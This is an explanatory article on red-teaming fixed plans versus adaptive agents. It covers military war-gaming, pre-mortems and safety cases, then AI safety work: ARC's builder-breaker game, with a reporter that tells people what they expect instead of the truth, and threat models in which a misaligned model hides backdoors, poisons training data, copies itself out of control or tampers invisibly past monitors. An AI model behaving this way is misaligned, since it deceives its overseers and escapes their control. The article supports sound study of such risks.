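# Red-teaming plans and red-teaming agents in open-ended environments

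## What it takes to fault a plan and to fault an agent

Red teaming means assigning people or programs to find out how a plan or system fails, by acting as an opponent or hostile reviewer would. It began in the armed forces and later spread to computer security and artificial intelligence (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025).

Practitioners use "red team" for two different jobs. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines a red team as a group that rigorously analyses and challenges an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions. It calls a team that takes on an adversary's viewpoint a red cell, and notes that people often confuse the two. In the computer-security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a red team is closer to the British red cell. It is an authorised group that emulates an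 adversary's attack on an organisation to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work. People who test generative AI disagree along similar lines. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at outside testing firms described simulating hackers, while staff at technology companies described judging a system's responses and the human factors around them.

The disagreement matters because a written plan stays the same while a staff officer reviews it, whereas the defenders of a working organisation can notice an attack and change what they do.

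### Plans, branching plans and agents

A plan is a course of action that someone fixes in advance. The simplest kind is a sequence of actions in a set order, which *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (2013) lists as a "totally ordered" plan. In a branching plan, or conditional plan, the next step depends on the current step and how it turned out. For example, the plan might be "Cross by the bridge; if the bridge is down, use the ford", with both branches written before anyone sets out.

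An agent is a person, organisation or program that chooses each action after seeing the results of earlier ones. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes open-loop from closed-loop systems by their policy, π, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action. In an open-loop system the policy is π(aₜ | o₀), so the action at time t depends only on the first observation and the whole sequence is settled at the start. In a closed-loop system it is π(aₜ | hₜ), where hₜ is the history of everything the agent has observed, done and received as reward up to then.

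Developers of AI systems make much the same distinction. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for software developers, a "workflow" runs language models along predefined code paths, while an "agent" lets the model direct its own process. The company recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can specify the path in advance. The EU's AI Act does not define "agent", but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) includes among an agent's features that it evaluates the results of its actions and may then retry, change approach or escalate. The ability to change approach troubles a red team most. An agent reroutes when someone blocks the sequence of actions it was using and it reaches the same outcome by another.

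A branching plan lies between a fixed sequence and an agent. Like an agent, it responds to events, but only to events its author foresaw and only with responses its author chose.

A fault is a circumstance or an opposing move that makes a stated claim about a plan or an agent false. A washed-out bridge is a fault if the claim is that a convoy will cross it and arrive by noon, but not if the claim is only that the convoy will leave at dawn. This definition is broader than the engineering usage in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, which treats faults, errors and failures as separate threats to a system.

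### Closed and open-ended environments

How far a branching plan can stand in for an agent depends on the environment. An environment is closed if someone can fully specify its possible states and moves in advance. *The Planning Spectrum* (Pistore and Vardi, 2011) describes a closed environment using a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions, and a list of the states each action may lead to. Its example is three blocks on a table, which have 13 possible states: one with every block on the table, six with a two-block tower, and six with a three-block tower. Chance plays a part, since a block may slip and bring the tower down, or something may bump the table, but the environment is still closed because the list covers every possible mishap.

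An open-ended environment is one whose states and moves nobody can list in full. The web is the usual example in AI, and Li and colleagues describe its state transitions as intractable to model.

In a closed environment, a branching plan can in principle do anything an agent can. Pistore and Vardi define a plan as a function from the history of states so far to the next action, which makes it the same kind of object as a closed-loop policy. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed having a computer build such plans for robots. A "universal plan" contains a suitable reaction to each anticipated situation, and the environment's behaviour determines which part of the plan runs.

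In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg made a counting argument against universal plans. A robot with n independent yes-or-no sensors can face 2ⁿ situations, and a universal plan has to give an action for each. Ginsberg compared the number of possible universal plans with the number of different circuits that can be built from a given number of logic gates. He found that there are enough circuits for every plan only when the number of gates is on the order of 2ⁿ, which is about a billion gates for 30 sensors. Even the toy task of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake" has more than 9!, or 362,880, situations.

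The count concerns universal plans in general, and a particular task may need a far smaller plan. Schoppers roughly made this defence, according to the summary of the debate in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (2000), arguing that real planning problems have structure a planner can exploit. Ginsberg did not object to planning for all the reasonably likely contingencies.

Ginsberg's other argument needs no arithmetic and is harder to answer. Schoppers had imagined a baby who wanders about knocking over the blocks. Ginsberg supposed that the baby keeps moving the first block while the builder is bringing the second. After putting the first block back a few times, the builder will try something new, such as carrying both blocks at once, placing the second block first, or locking the baby in the bathroom. Which of these is sensible depends on details such as whose baby it is. A reviewer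 of the original two-step plan could correctly object that the baby would defeat it, but this would show very little about whether the tower gets built, because the builder can change the plan.

### The success claim and the safety claim

People make two kinds of claims about plans and agents, and a red team attacks each kind differently. The success claim is that a plan or agent will reach its goal despite opposition. The safety claim is that an agent will never reach some forbidden outcome, whatever happens.

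Computer science has a close parallel in the distinction between safety and liveness properties. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property of a program as a set of permitted executions, where an execution is an infinite sequence of states. A safety property, such as "the agent never deletes the backups", rules out a "bad thing". If an execution violates it, the bad thing has happened by an identifiable point, and nothing that follows can repair the violation. A liveness property, such as "the agent eventually finishes the migration", requires a "good thing" to happen eventually. No finite record of failure can refute it, because the good thing could still happen later. If the migration is due by Friday, however, anyone can check on Friday whether it was done. The success claims that red teams meet in practice usually come with a deadline or a budget, so a finite test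 can refute them.

Either of the two claims can be true when the other is false. A system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as the software newsletter Computer Things points out, but it never achieves anything. An agent that finishes the migration by deleting the backups achieves its goal but violates a safety property.

To refute the claim that a fixed plan will succeed, a red team needs to show that one of its necessary steps fails, since the plan depends on all of them. A plan can survive the loss of a step that its goal does not require. The planner may repair the plan, but the result is a new plan with a new success claim, and the red team can start again.

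An agent's success claim is that some route will work. To refute it, a red team has to block every route the agent could find. A set of blocks that does this is a cut, and the difficulty depends on the size of the smallest cut. It also depends on the agent, because a route that a clumsy agent would never find needs no block but may need one against a more capable agent.

One open route to the forbidden outcome is enough to refute the safety claim, so the red team's task looks as easy as it was with the fixed plan. Repair is different, because closing the route that the red team found does not make the claim true again. The claim covers every route, so the burden shifts to the defender, who has to show that all of them are closed.

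Pistore and Vardi make the same point more precisely for closed environments. They picture a game in which a hostile player picks the outcomes of actions to make the plan fail and a friendly player picks them to make it succeed. A "strong" plan reaches its goal even if the hostile player picks every outcome, so a critic can refute the claim that a plan is strong with one failed execution. A "weak" plan reaches its goal if the friendly player picks every outcome, so a critic can refute the claim that a plan is weak only by showing that every execution fails. A "strong cyclic" plan, such as trying to pick up an object until it works, falls between the two because every partial execution can still continue to the goal. Pistore and Vardi proved that these are the only three grades when the goal is to reach some state.

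An agent that reroutes resembles a strong cyclic plan. A dead end, meaning a point that the agent can reach and from which no continuation leads to the goal, refutes the claim that it will succeed, but a setback does not. The comparison fits less well when the agent faces a human opponent. A strong cyclic plan is allowed to fail if the object slips from the robot's hand every time, forever. Pistore and Vardi regard that as usually acceptable, and it is when outcomes depend on luck, but a human opponent may be willing to knock the object away every time.

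### Three routes to one outcome

If a plan has five necessary steps, and each works 95% of the time independently of the others, the plan succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774).

Suppose an agent instead has three separate routes to the same goal, each made of five such steps, and can switch to another route when one fails. It misses the goal only if all three routes fail, which has a probability of (1 − 0.774)³ ≈ 0.012, so it succeeds about 98.8% of the time. If a red team breaks a step in one route, that route is certain to fail, but the agent still succeeds about 95% of the time with the other two.

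Next, suppose the three routes lead to a forbidden outcome, and a defender puts a block on each that holds 90% of the time. The safety claim is true only if all three blocks hold, which has a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729, or about 73%. This calculation leaves out the agent's own unreliability, because a claim meant to hold whatever happens cannot depend on the agent failing. With ten routes, the probability drops to 35%, and raising it to 99% would take blocks that each hold about 99.9% of the time.

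All of these figures assume independence, and real steps, routes and blocks often fail for shared reasons. The opposite extreme is a world in which they always fail together:

| | Independent failures | Failures that always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Five-step plan succeeds | 77.4% | 95% |
| At least one of three routes works | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| All three blocks hold | 72.9% | 90% |

In the middle row, the routes fail together, but the steps within a route remain independent. Shared causes make the plan and the set of blocks more likely to succeed, and they remove most of the agent's advantage from having alternatives.

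A partial correlation is enough to do this. If the three routes share only their first step, the agent's success rate falls from 98.8% to about 94.4%, so it fails nearly five times as often, and a red team can close all three routes by breaking that step. The US Army's University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies teaches reviewers to look for such shared dependencies. In one exercise in its *Red Team Handbook*, the reviewer writes down what each task in a plan depends on and counts the repetitions. A dependency that turns up in 15 of 20 tasks may well be worth reporting to the commander.

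Assuming independence also leaves out the opponent's ability to try again. "Holds 90% of the time" could mean that a block was built correctly with probability 0.9 and that a correct block never gives way. Repeated attempts then gain an attacker nothing, and the probability that all three blocks hold is still 73%. It could also mean that a block stops nine attempts in ten. An agent that can try each of the three routes ten times then has 30 separate chances to get through, and the probability that the blocks stop all of them is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

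The example also assumes that there are only three routes. If the agent finds a fourth that the defender never thought of, it doesn't matter how well the defender blocked the other three.

### Checking every fault

Because the fourth route was unlisted, "every fault" has to mean every fault in a declared set. Exhaustive faulting checks all of them, by enumeration or by proof, so the size of the job depends on the set the reviewer declares. For the five-step plan, there are five cases to check if the set is "any single step fails" and 31 if it is "any combination of steps fails". For the agent with three separate five-step routes, there are 32,767 combinations, and more cases if an opponent can also choose when to cause the failures.

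A proof can establish a safety property without enumerating every execution. Alpern and Schneider note that such proofs rest on an invariance argument, which shows that some condition holds at the start, that every permitted step preserves it, and that it excludes the bad thing. The argument can cover infinitely many executions at once, but only if they consist of steps that somebody declared to be permitted.

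In a closed environment, the declared set can in principle contain every fault, and the remaining obstacle is the work of going through it. In an open-ended environment, a reviewer can go through the whole set and still not know what it left out. Testers therefore have to estimate the residual risk (the chance of failure that remains after testing and repair) from a finite number of trials. Whether exhaustive faulting is feasible depends on how large the declared set is, whether its structure allows a proof, and whether anyone has good reason to think it is complete.

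## A military staff tests its own course of action

Military staffs look for faults in their own plans before anyone carries them out, often by playing a war game around a map. They test a course of action, a proposed way to carry out a mission that sets out which units will do what, when, where and why. In the US Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020), the staff plays the war game after drafting its courses of action and before the commander chooses one. The players should be the officers who drafted the courses, joined by trained red team members if the unit has any.

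### Playing a turn

The leader of the game, often the chief of staff, first works out how many turns the staff has time to play. The leader then decides which friendly units to list, what to assume, where every unit starts and which critical events to examine. A critical event is usually a complicated action that several units must coordinate, such as a river crossing. The intelligence officer plays the enemy. In *What if…?* (2002), a Marine Corps Association article by Marine planning staff, each friendly course of action faces selected enemy courses and never another friendly one.

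A turn consists of an action, a reaction and a counteraction. In one US Army example, a friendly task force attacks an enemy company at an objective called Sword. A second enemy company, at Objective Club, counterattacks, and another friendly task force suppresses it. The leader then decides the outcome, either with a calculator that estimates casualties from the two sides' combat power or by judgement alone. The staff writes down which units the fight required, how long it took, what decision the commander would have faced and what the commander would need to know to make it. In the example, that was the location of the enemy's armoured reserve.

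These notes turn a fixed plan into a branching one. In one sample entry from the guide, the commander commits the reserve if the enemy breaks through a certain line while 1st Battalion is at 60% of its combat power.

When friendly forces are attacking, they move twice in each turn and the enemy moves once. According to Marine Corps University's *COA War Game*, a training script, this is because the game exists to validate and refine the friendly course of action, not the enemy's. In the Army's version, the friendly side can use its second move, the "counteraction", to change what it did earlier in the turn after seeing the enemy's reaction. This is allowed because nobody has carried out the plan yet. When the friendly side is defending, the enemy moves first and last, but the intelligence officer still does not try to improve the enemy's course of action.

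The staff improves its own plan each turn but not the enemy's. Because the staff has fitted its plan to the reactions it saw, a win in the game is weak evidence that the plan will succeed. The umpire also works for the side that wrote the plan. The Army tries to limit the bias by telling players in its ground rules not to defend a course of action just because they wrote it, or get frustrated with an intelligence officer who plays the enemy well.

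### Belts, avenues and boxes

According to the Army's planning figures, a moderately trained staff needs 30 to 45 minutes to describe the starting positions, another 30 to 45 minutes for the first turn, and 30 minutes for each further turn. In three hours it can play four or five turns of one course of action. A brigade's turn usually covers six to eight hours of fighting, so those turns represent between one and two days. If the staff has to test three courses in the same three hours, it has an hour for each, which is barely enough for one turn.

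The staff therefore has to choose which part of the operation to examine, and the Army teaches three methods for doing so. The belt method divides the area into strips, or belts, that run across its full width, and the staff plays out the events in each belt in order. It suits operations that happen in phases. For a river crossing, the belts might be the near bank, the river and the far bank. Because each belt spans the whole area, the staff considers every force that can affect an event. A staff short of time can use up to three belts and leave gaps between them.

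In the avenue-in-depth method, the staff follows one line of approach at a time, beginning with the operation that decides the mission. This method works for an attack, or for a defence on ground that keeps units from supporting one another. The box method is the quickest. The staff examines one critical place, such as a landing zone, in detail and assumes that friendly units can handle most of what happens elsewhere.

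Each method can miss a different kind of fault. A staff that studies one avenue at a time may overlook an enemy force that moves between avenues, and a staff that leaves gaps between belts will not see what happens in them. With the box method, the staff usually starts its game at a critical event partway through the operation, so it has to assume where everyone will be by then. If the approach march goes badly, units may never reach those positions.

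### Counting the lines of play

Suppose an operation has ten critical events. The enemy can react to each in three ways, and the friendly side can counter each reaction in three ways. Each event can then go nine ways, so the operation has 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, lines of play. At 30 minutes a turn, playing them all without a break would take about 224,000 years, even if the staff played each shared opening only once.

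A staff with three friendly courses and two enemy courses plays six games, and each game follows a single line.

The comparison slightly overstates the staff's difficulty. If the staff has already decided how it will answer each reaction, only the enemy's choices vary, and the number of lines falls to 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The ten events affect one another, so the staff cannot simply examine each one separately, which would take 90 turns, or 45 hours. A battalion that loses half its vehicles at the first river has fewer for the second, and a staff that plays the second crossing in its own box will see this only if it remembers to start with the losses.

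A computer program that judged a million lines a second would finish all 3.5 billion in about an hour. But it would need rules good enough to judge each line correctly, and somebody would have to supply the three reactions to each event, so the search would be exhaustive only for the reactions on that list.

### The most likely and most dangerous enemy

The US Army has staffs identify two enemy courses in particular during the war game, the most likely and the most dangerous. A staff that plays only these two can leave out most of what the enemy might do. Suppose the enemy has five possible courses with probabilities of 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, and the last is the most dangerous. Playing only the first and last leaves a 60% chance that the enemy takes a course the staff never played.

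The ranking can also go out of date during the game. The most dangerous enemy course depends on the friendly plan, which the staff changes after seeing each reaction. If the staff moves the reserve north to meet the most dangerous attack, an attack in the south that looked harmless at the start may become the worst case.

A real enemy can also change its course of action partway through. The Marine planners ask for an opponent that "thinks and acts with an independent will", but playing selected enemy courses of action limits that independence. The enemy is then closer to a branching plan than to an agent. Free play removes this limit by letting the opponent choose its own moves, as happened for a time in the US exercise Millennium Challenge 2002.

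Military planners reasonably reply that the purpose of the game is to improve the plan, not to certify it. The Army tells the leader to remind everyone of this purpose before play begins. The Marine Corps Association article says it is "not good enough" to test a course and list its weaknesses, because planners must also fix them. If a single game reveals that the force has no bridging equipment for its river crossing, the game was worth playing, however many other lines of play remain untested.

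The reply is convincing as long as nobody cites the game as proof that the plan will work. Even then, it does not fully answer the objection about enemy courses. Moving the reserve north improves the plan against one enemy course and weakens it against another, so a staff that games the wrong courses can make its plan worse.

### AI planners, opponents and umpires

AI could let a staff play many more games. In a November 2025 exercise at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, an AI agent produced the enemy's reactions and student officers checked them. The Army reported that the students played more turns and that the agent exposed blind spots in their courses of action.

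The US Air Force has measured how well AI writes plans, which is a different task from attacking them. In one experiment in its DASH series, two vendors' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. The Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that evaluators in the next experiment judged 97% of the best system's courses of action viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those written by people. The people took about 19 minutes, and the AI systems took less than one.

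These figures concern whether a course could work, and are weak evidence of how it would fare against an enemy trying to stop it. Generating so many plans also makes review the bottleneck, since playing a single 30-minute turn for each of 6,000 solutions would take 3,000 hours. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that errors in the AI-written plans were subtle, such as the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, so reviewers cannot simply skim the plans.

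A staff may face much the same enemy behavior in every game it plays against an AI opponent, even over a hundred games. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) discusses experiments by Kenneth Payne of King's College London in which three frontier language models played one another in simulated nuclear crises. Tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of the games. These were not staff war games, but a staff whose AI opponent used nuclear weapons that consistently would learn little about enemies that were less inclined to use them.

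The best measurements concern AI umpires. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested them on nine games of an exercise with scripted players. A player states the odds that an action will succeed, the umpire turns those odds into a target number, and a 20-sided die decides the result. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed, so only a different ruling could change the outcome of any of the 378 actions. Running the same umpire a second time changed 3% to 6% of outcomes when it adjusted a target taken from a rulebook, and 14% to 16% when it set the target freely.

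Small inconsistencies add up over a game. If each of ten turns depended on one free ruling, and each ruling had an independent 15% chance of changing, a second run would differ in at least one turn about 80% of the time. With a 5% chance per ruling, it would differ about 40% of the time. Totals can hide these changes. A panel of four AI umpires changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successful actions changed by only 8 because most of the changes cancelled out. A commander cares which actions failed, because winning a skirmish elsewhere does not make up for losing the bridge.

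Epstein did not test human umpires, who may be either more consistent or less. But a staff leader who rules by judgement alone is using the free method, and usually rules only once per turn, with no second run.

### Checking the assumptions

Running more war games does not test an assumption they all share. In US Army planning, an assumption is something the staff accepts as true without proof. It must be valid, meaning likely to be true, and necessary, meaning that planning cannot continue without it. Leaders treat an assumption that meets both criteria as a fact, so the staff normally does not test it in the war game.

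Requiring each assumption to be necessary keeps the list short. The Army warns that a plan with too many assumptions is more likely to be invalid, for the same reason that a plan with many necessary steps is more likely to fail.

In a key assumptions check, the reviewer writes down the assumptions behind the main judgements and asks why each should be true, what could make it false and what would happen to the plan if it were false. In the Army's example, a commander assumes that a battalion from the United States will be available in 30 days. This depends on several smaller assumptions about preparation, travel time, usable ports and airfields, the weather and enemy interference. Splitting up the assumption gives the staff specific things to find out, such as whether the port can unload the battalion's vehicles.

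The US Army's *MDMP & Risk*, an article on the Army's planning process, criticises staffs for listing everything they do not yet know. It recommends a short list of the assumptions that matter most. A short list carries its own risk. The staff can prepare for a stated assumption to turn out false, so an assumption that nobody stated may do more harm.

The Army requires a staff to write branches for use if one or more key assumptions prove false. With five assumptions, there are 32 combinations of true and false. The original plan covers the case where all five are true, and one branch for each assumption covers the five cases where exactly one is false. The other 26 have no branch. If the assumptions are independent and each is 90% likely to be true, those 26 have a combined probability of only about 8%, so writing five branches is a sensible use of the staff's time. This argument is weaker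 when assumptions can fail for the same reason. A storm that closes the port may also ground the aircraft, and the staff would then need two branches at once, which might both rely on the same trucks.

### The pre-mortem

A key assumptions check works on assumptions that somebody has noticed. The pre-mortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in a 2007 article, is a way to get people to mention other assumptions. The leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person, working alone, writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including any they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time, and the project manager uses the combined list to strengthen the plan.

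*The premortem*, Collins's review of the technique and its evidence, retells one of Klein's examples. A team was developing algorithms for air-campaign planners, and during the premortem a member who had been silent until then said that the software would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) compared the pre-mortem with other forms of critique by having 178 university students evaluate a response plan for H1N1 influenza. *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) lists the five conditions as a pre-mortem, pros and cons, cons only, a critique and a control. According to Collins, the pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. After the students proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem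 group.

The main result is a drop in confidence, which is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. A method that made people doubt good and bad plans equally would produce the same drop. In a 1989 experiment, people who imagined that an event had already happened gave about 30% more reasons for it. Klein's article cited this as a 30% improvement in correctly identifying reasons, but, as Collins points out, the experiment did not assess the quality of the reasons.

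Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) came closer to testing whether a pre-mortem finds real faults. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to identify risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a pre-mortem and others used brainstorming. The plan came from a historical case, so a panel of experts could compare each team's risks with what had gone wrong. The pre-mortem teams identified more risks that were creative and plausible, and they better anticipated the rare, serious problems that the original planners had missed.

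Experience inside the Pentagon also favours pre-mortems, though this evidence is less controlled. An external red team reviewed about two dozen joint military concepts and strategies between 2002 and 2007, and learned something new from every pre-mortem, according to an Atlantic Council article. The article also warns that a plan's opponents inside government could misuse the results by announcing that reviewers found a dozen major problems within an hour. A determined team could probably find that many in any large plan, so the count means little until someone checks how likely and how serious each problem is.

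Finding a fault also does not ensure that anyone fixes it. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi (2021) reported three experiments and a pilot in which a total of 2,345 participants made sports predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. Pre-mortems reduced participants' confidence but made them more likely to blame failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. Participants who did pre-mortems were no more likely than the comparison groups to do anything to improve their results.

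People working alone on a bet or a diet may behave differently from a team with a shared plan, but *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) reports something similar in ten teams on year-long projects. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to mitigate them. One of the main reasons was that their games were too complex, yet few teams revised their plans to simplify them.

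## Reviewers look for counterexamples to AI safety proposals

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, use a stricter version of the pre-mortem on proposals for training AI. They must explain how a proposal could fail in enough detail to check the explanation for contradictions, and one good explanation is enough to reject the proposal.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described this approach in *My research methodology* (2021). He thinks of a training method, tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces a dangerously misaligned AI, and looks for another method if the story holds up. ARC's report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents the approach as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a world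 in which it fails, including how the AI represents its surroundings and what the training would produce. This world can be unlikely, but it must be consistent with itself and with what researchers know about machine learning. The builder then revises the strategy and the breaker tries again. One person can play both roles, and the game doesn't require training a model.

### The diamond in the vault

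The report's running example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI operates the vault because it has too many sensors and moving parts for a person to control. The AI has a predictor that takes a proposed series of actions and forecasts what the cameras will show. The AI searches for actions whose forecast video looks good to people.

A thief could defeat this by taking the diamond and putting a picture of it in front of the camera, so that the video looks normal. But the predictor's internal state may well represent the theft, since keeping track of objects is a good way to predict video. This information is the "latent knowledge" in the report's title. The builder's task is to train a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal state and truthfully answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?"

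The builder first proposes collecting many scenes in which people are sure of the answer and training the reporter to give the same answers. The breaker replies that two very different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor has registered about the diamond, while a "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would say. Both would match every label on 10,000 scenes that people judged correctly, and another million scenes of the same kind would not distinguish them. They disagree about the scene with the picture in front of the camera, which people cannot label correctly because the picture fools them. Labelling errors would make the human simulator score higher than the direct translator. If people misjudged 100 of the 10,000 scenes, the human simulator would still match every label, while the direct translator would match only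 9,900.

The builder might next propose that AI assistants help people study the vault until they understand everything the predictor does, so that even a simulated person would give the right answer. The breaker describes a world in which training finds ways to predict the video that would take people and their assistants far too long to discover. In that world, the reporter simulates a very well-informed person who is still wrong about thefts that only the predictor can follow.

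Another revision changes only the training. A human simulator has to contain a model of how a person thinks, which seems complicated, so the builder penalises complicated reporters. The breaker objects that the translator could be even more complicated. Suppose a model of a person takes a million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). If the predictor represents the world in terms of objects, as people do, a translator might need only 100,000, and the penalty favours the translator. If the predictor uses concepts that no person has, the translator might need ten million, and the penalty favours the human simulator. Penalising slow reporters instead has a similar weakness, because translating from a large and strange predictor may take longer than simulating a person.

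ARC invited outsiders to play the builder in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32, according to its *ELK prize results* (2022), but none solved the problem.

The builder's plan is a training strategy, and the breaker attacks the safety claim that this training will never produce a reporter that misleads people. If the builder rules out one misleading reporter, training may produce another that still fits the data, much as an AI agent may take the nearest strategy that nobody has blocked.

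### Whether one counterexample should be enough

The best argument for such a strict standard is that the failure in the vault would be hard to see. A human simulator passes every test that people can grade, so a developer who waits for bad results before rejecting the strategy may never get any. Experiments on today's models can also mislead if the failure appears only when a predictor understands things that people do not. The standard is also quick to apply. A breaker may need an afternoon to find a counterexample, while a builder could spend a year on an experiment that never tests the case that matters.

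The objection to this standard is that it rejects proposals that would work. Ordinary machine learning would have failed it. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks memorised the labels. A breaker could have argued from this that a network trained on correct labels might also memorise them and learn nothing about new pictures. That scenario is consistent, but in practice the same kinds of network do well on new pictures when the labels are correct. The existence of a bad solution that fits the data does not show that training will find it.

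Defenders of the standard can reply that image recognition is easy to check. Researchers hold back some labelled pictures and find out within minutes whether the network has merely memorised the rest. They can't do this for thefts that people are unable to detect, because nobody can label the examples. Rejection also need not be final. A builder who believes that translators are simpler than human simulators can state this as an assumption, and other researchers can use the counterexample to work out what to measure when they test it on real networks.

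This reply works well for deciding what to research, but less well for choosing between existing methods. Suppose ten methods all have counterexamples, and each method's probability of failing is between 1% and 60%. All ten fail the standard, which doesn't rank them. A developer who is going to train a model anyway needs the ranking, and one who is deciding whether to train it needs to know whether even 1% is too much. Both need an argument about their particular system, with evidence about how likely each failure is.

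### Safety cases and defeaters

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways call this kind of argument a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56 defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The author starts with a main claim, such as "this model will not sabotage our research", and keeps dividing it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. The main claim is usually that the system is safe enough, so a remote possibility of failure does not refute it, although it would in ARC's game.

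A defeater is a specific reason an argument might fail. *Eliminative Argumentation* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2015) sorts defeaters by the part of the argument they attack. For example, a developer might claim that monitoring would catch a model that tampered with training data, because a year of logs shows no sign of tampering. A rebutting defeater attacks the claim, for instance with a case of tampering that the monitors missed. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, for instance by suggesting that the logs may cover only half of the model's work. An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but attacks the inference from it to the claim, since a model that knew how to tamper invisibly would leave the same clean logs.

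Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence in a claim by counting how many of the identified defeaters have been eliminated. In their example, the claim is that a lamp will light when someone flicks a switch, and the possible defeaters are a dead bulb, a lack of power and a disconnected switch. Ruling out all three gives a score of three out of three. If a colleague then points out that the socket may be corroded, the score drops to three out of four, although the lamp has not changed. Because the score measures the share of listed defeaters that have been eliminated, a full score is easier to reach when the list is short.

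Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which argues that its current AI models pose little risk of catastrophe, lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could cause a disaster, such as hiding backdoors in code, corrupting the training data of later models, or copying itself out of the company's control. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a claim-by-claim blog commentary, Mowshowitz calls the list useful but disputes that it is sufficient, because Anthropic knew about these eight dangers when it prepared its answers. Its success with them would be evidence about unexpected dangers only if they had been a "held out test set", like the pictures that researchers keep back from an image classifier during training.

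Anthropic makes the sufficiency of its threat modelling one of its numbered claims, rather than simply assuming that its list of eight dangers is complete. This claim needs its own evidence, which good answers to the eight dangers do not provide. Mowshowitz offers evidence against it. The report's definition of misalignment leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy work, yet much of the damage in the OpenAI failures that led up to a hack of the AI company Hugging Face was incidental to what the models were trying to do.

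The report also divides the risk into three categories: misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. These categories cover every case, because any misalignment is either known or unknown and either broad or limited. But this doesn't mean the search for misalignment was exhaustive. Everything that nobody has thought of falls under "unknown", and the author still has to say how likely it is.

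An author can also overcount the defeaters that an argument has answered if the answers share an assumption. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to reason or act without leaving visible signs), and concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Eight separate answers therefore depend partly on this claim, just as many tasks in a military plan can depend on the same bridge.

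### METR's review of the August 2026 report

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its November 2026 review covered the August report's section on automated research and development (R&D), in which AI speeds up or takes over the work of building AI.

The public version of that section said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor matters because it is part of the threshold for dramatic acceleration in the company's safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

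METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's article on the dispute, describes how the private version of the report, which the reviewers had read, was less definite than the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less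 than two". The numerical difference is tiny, but the threshold is also two, so readers of the public version would conclude that Anthropic was below it when the private version left this uncertain.

METR also had much more than the text to work with. Brinsa reports that between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers who could explain them, though the company could refuse individual requests. Brinsa also reports that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to use the unreleased models.

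Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on what was removed. The heaviest redactions METR reported were in its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Brinsa, METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

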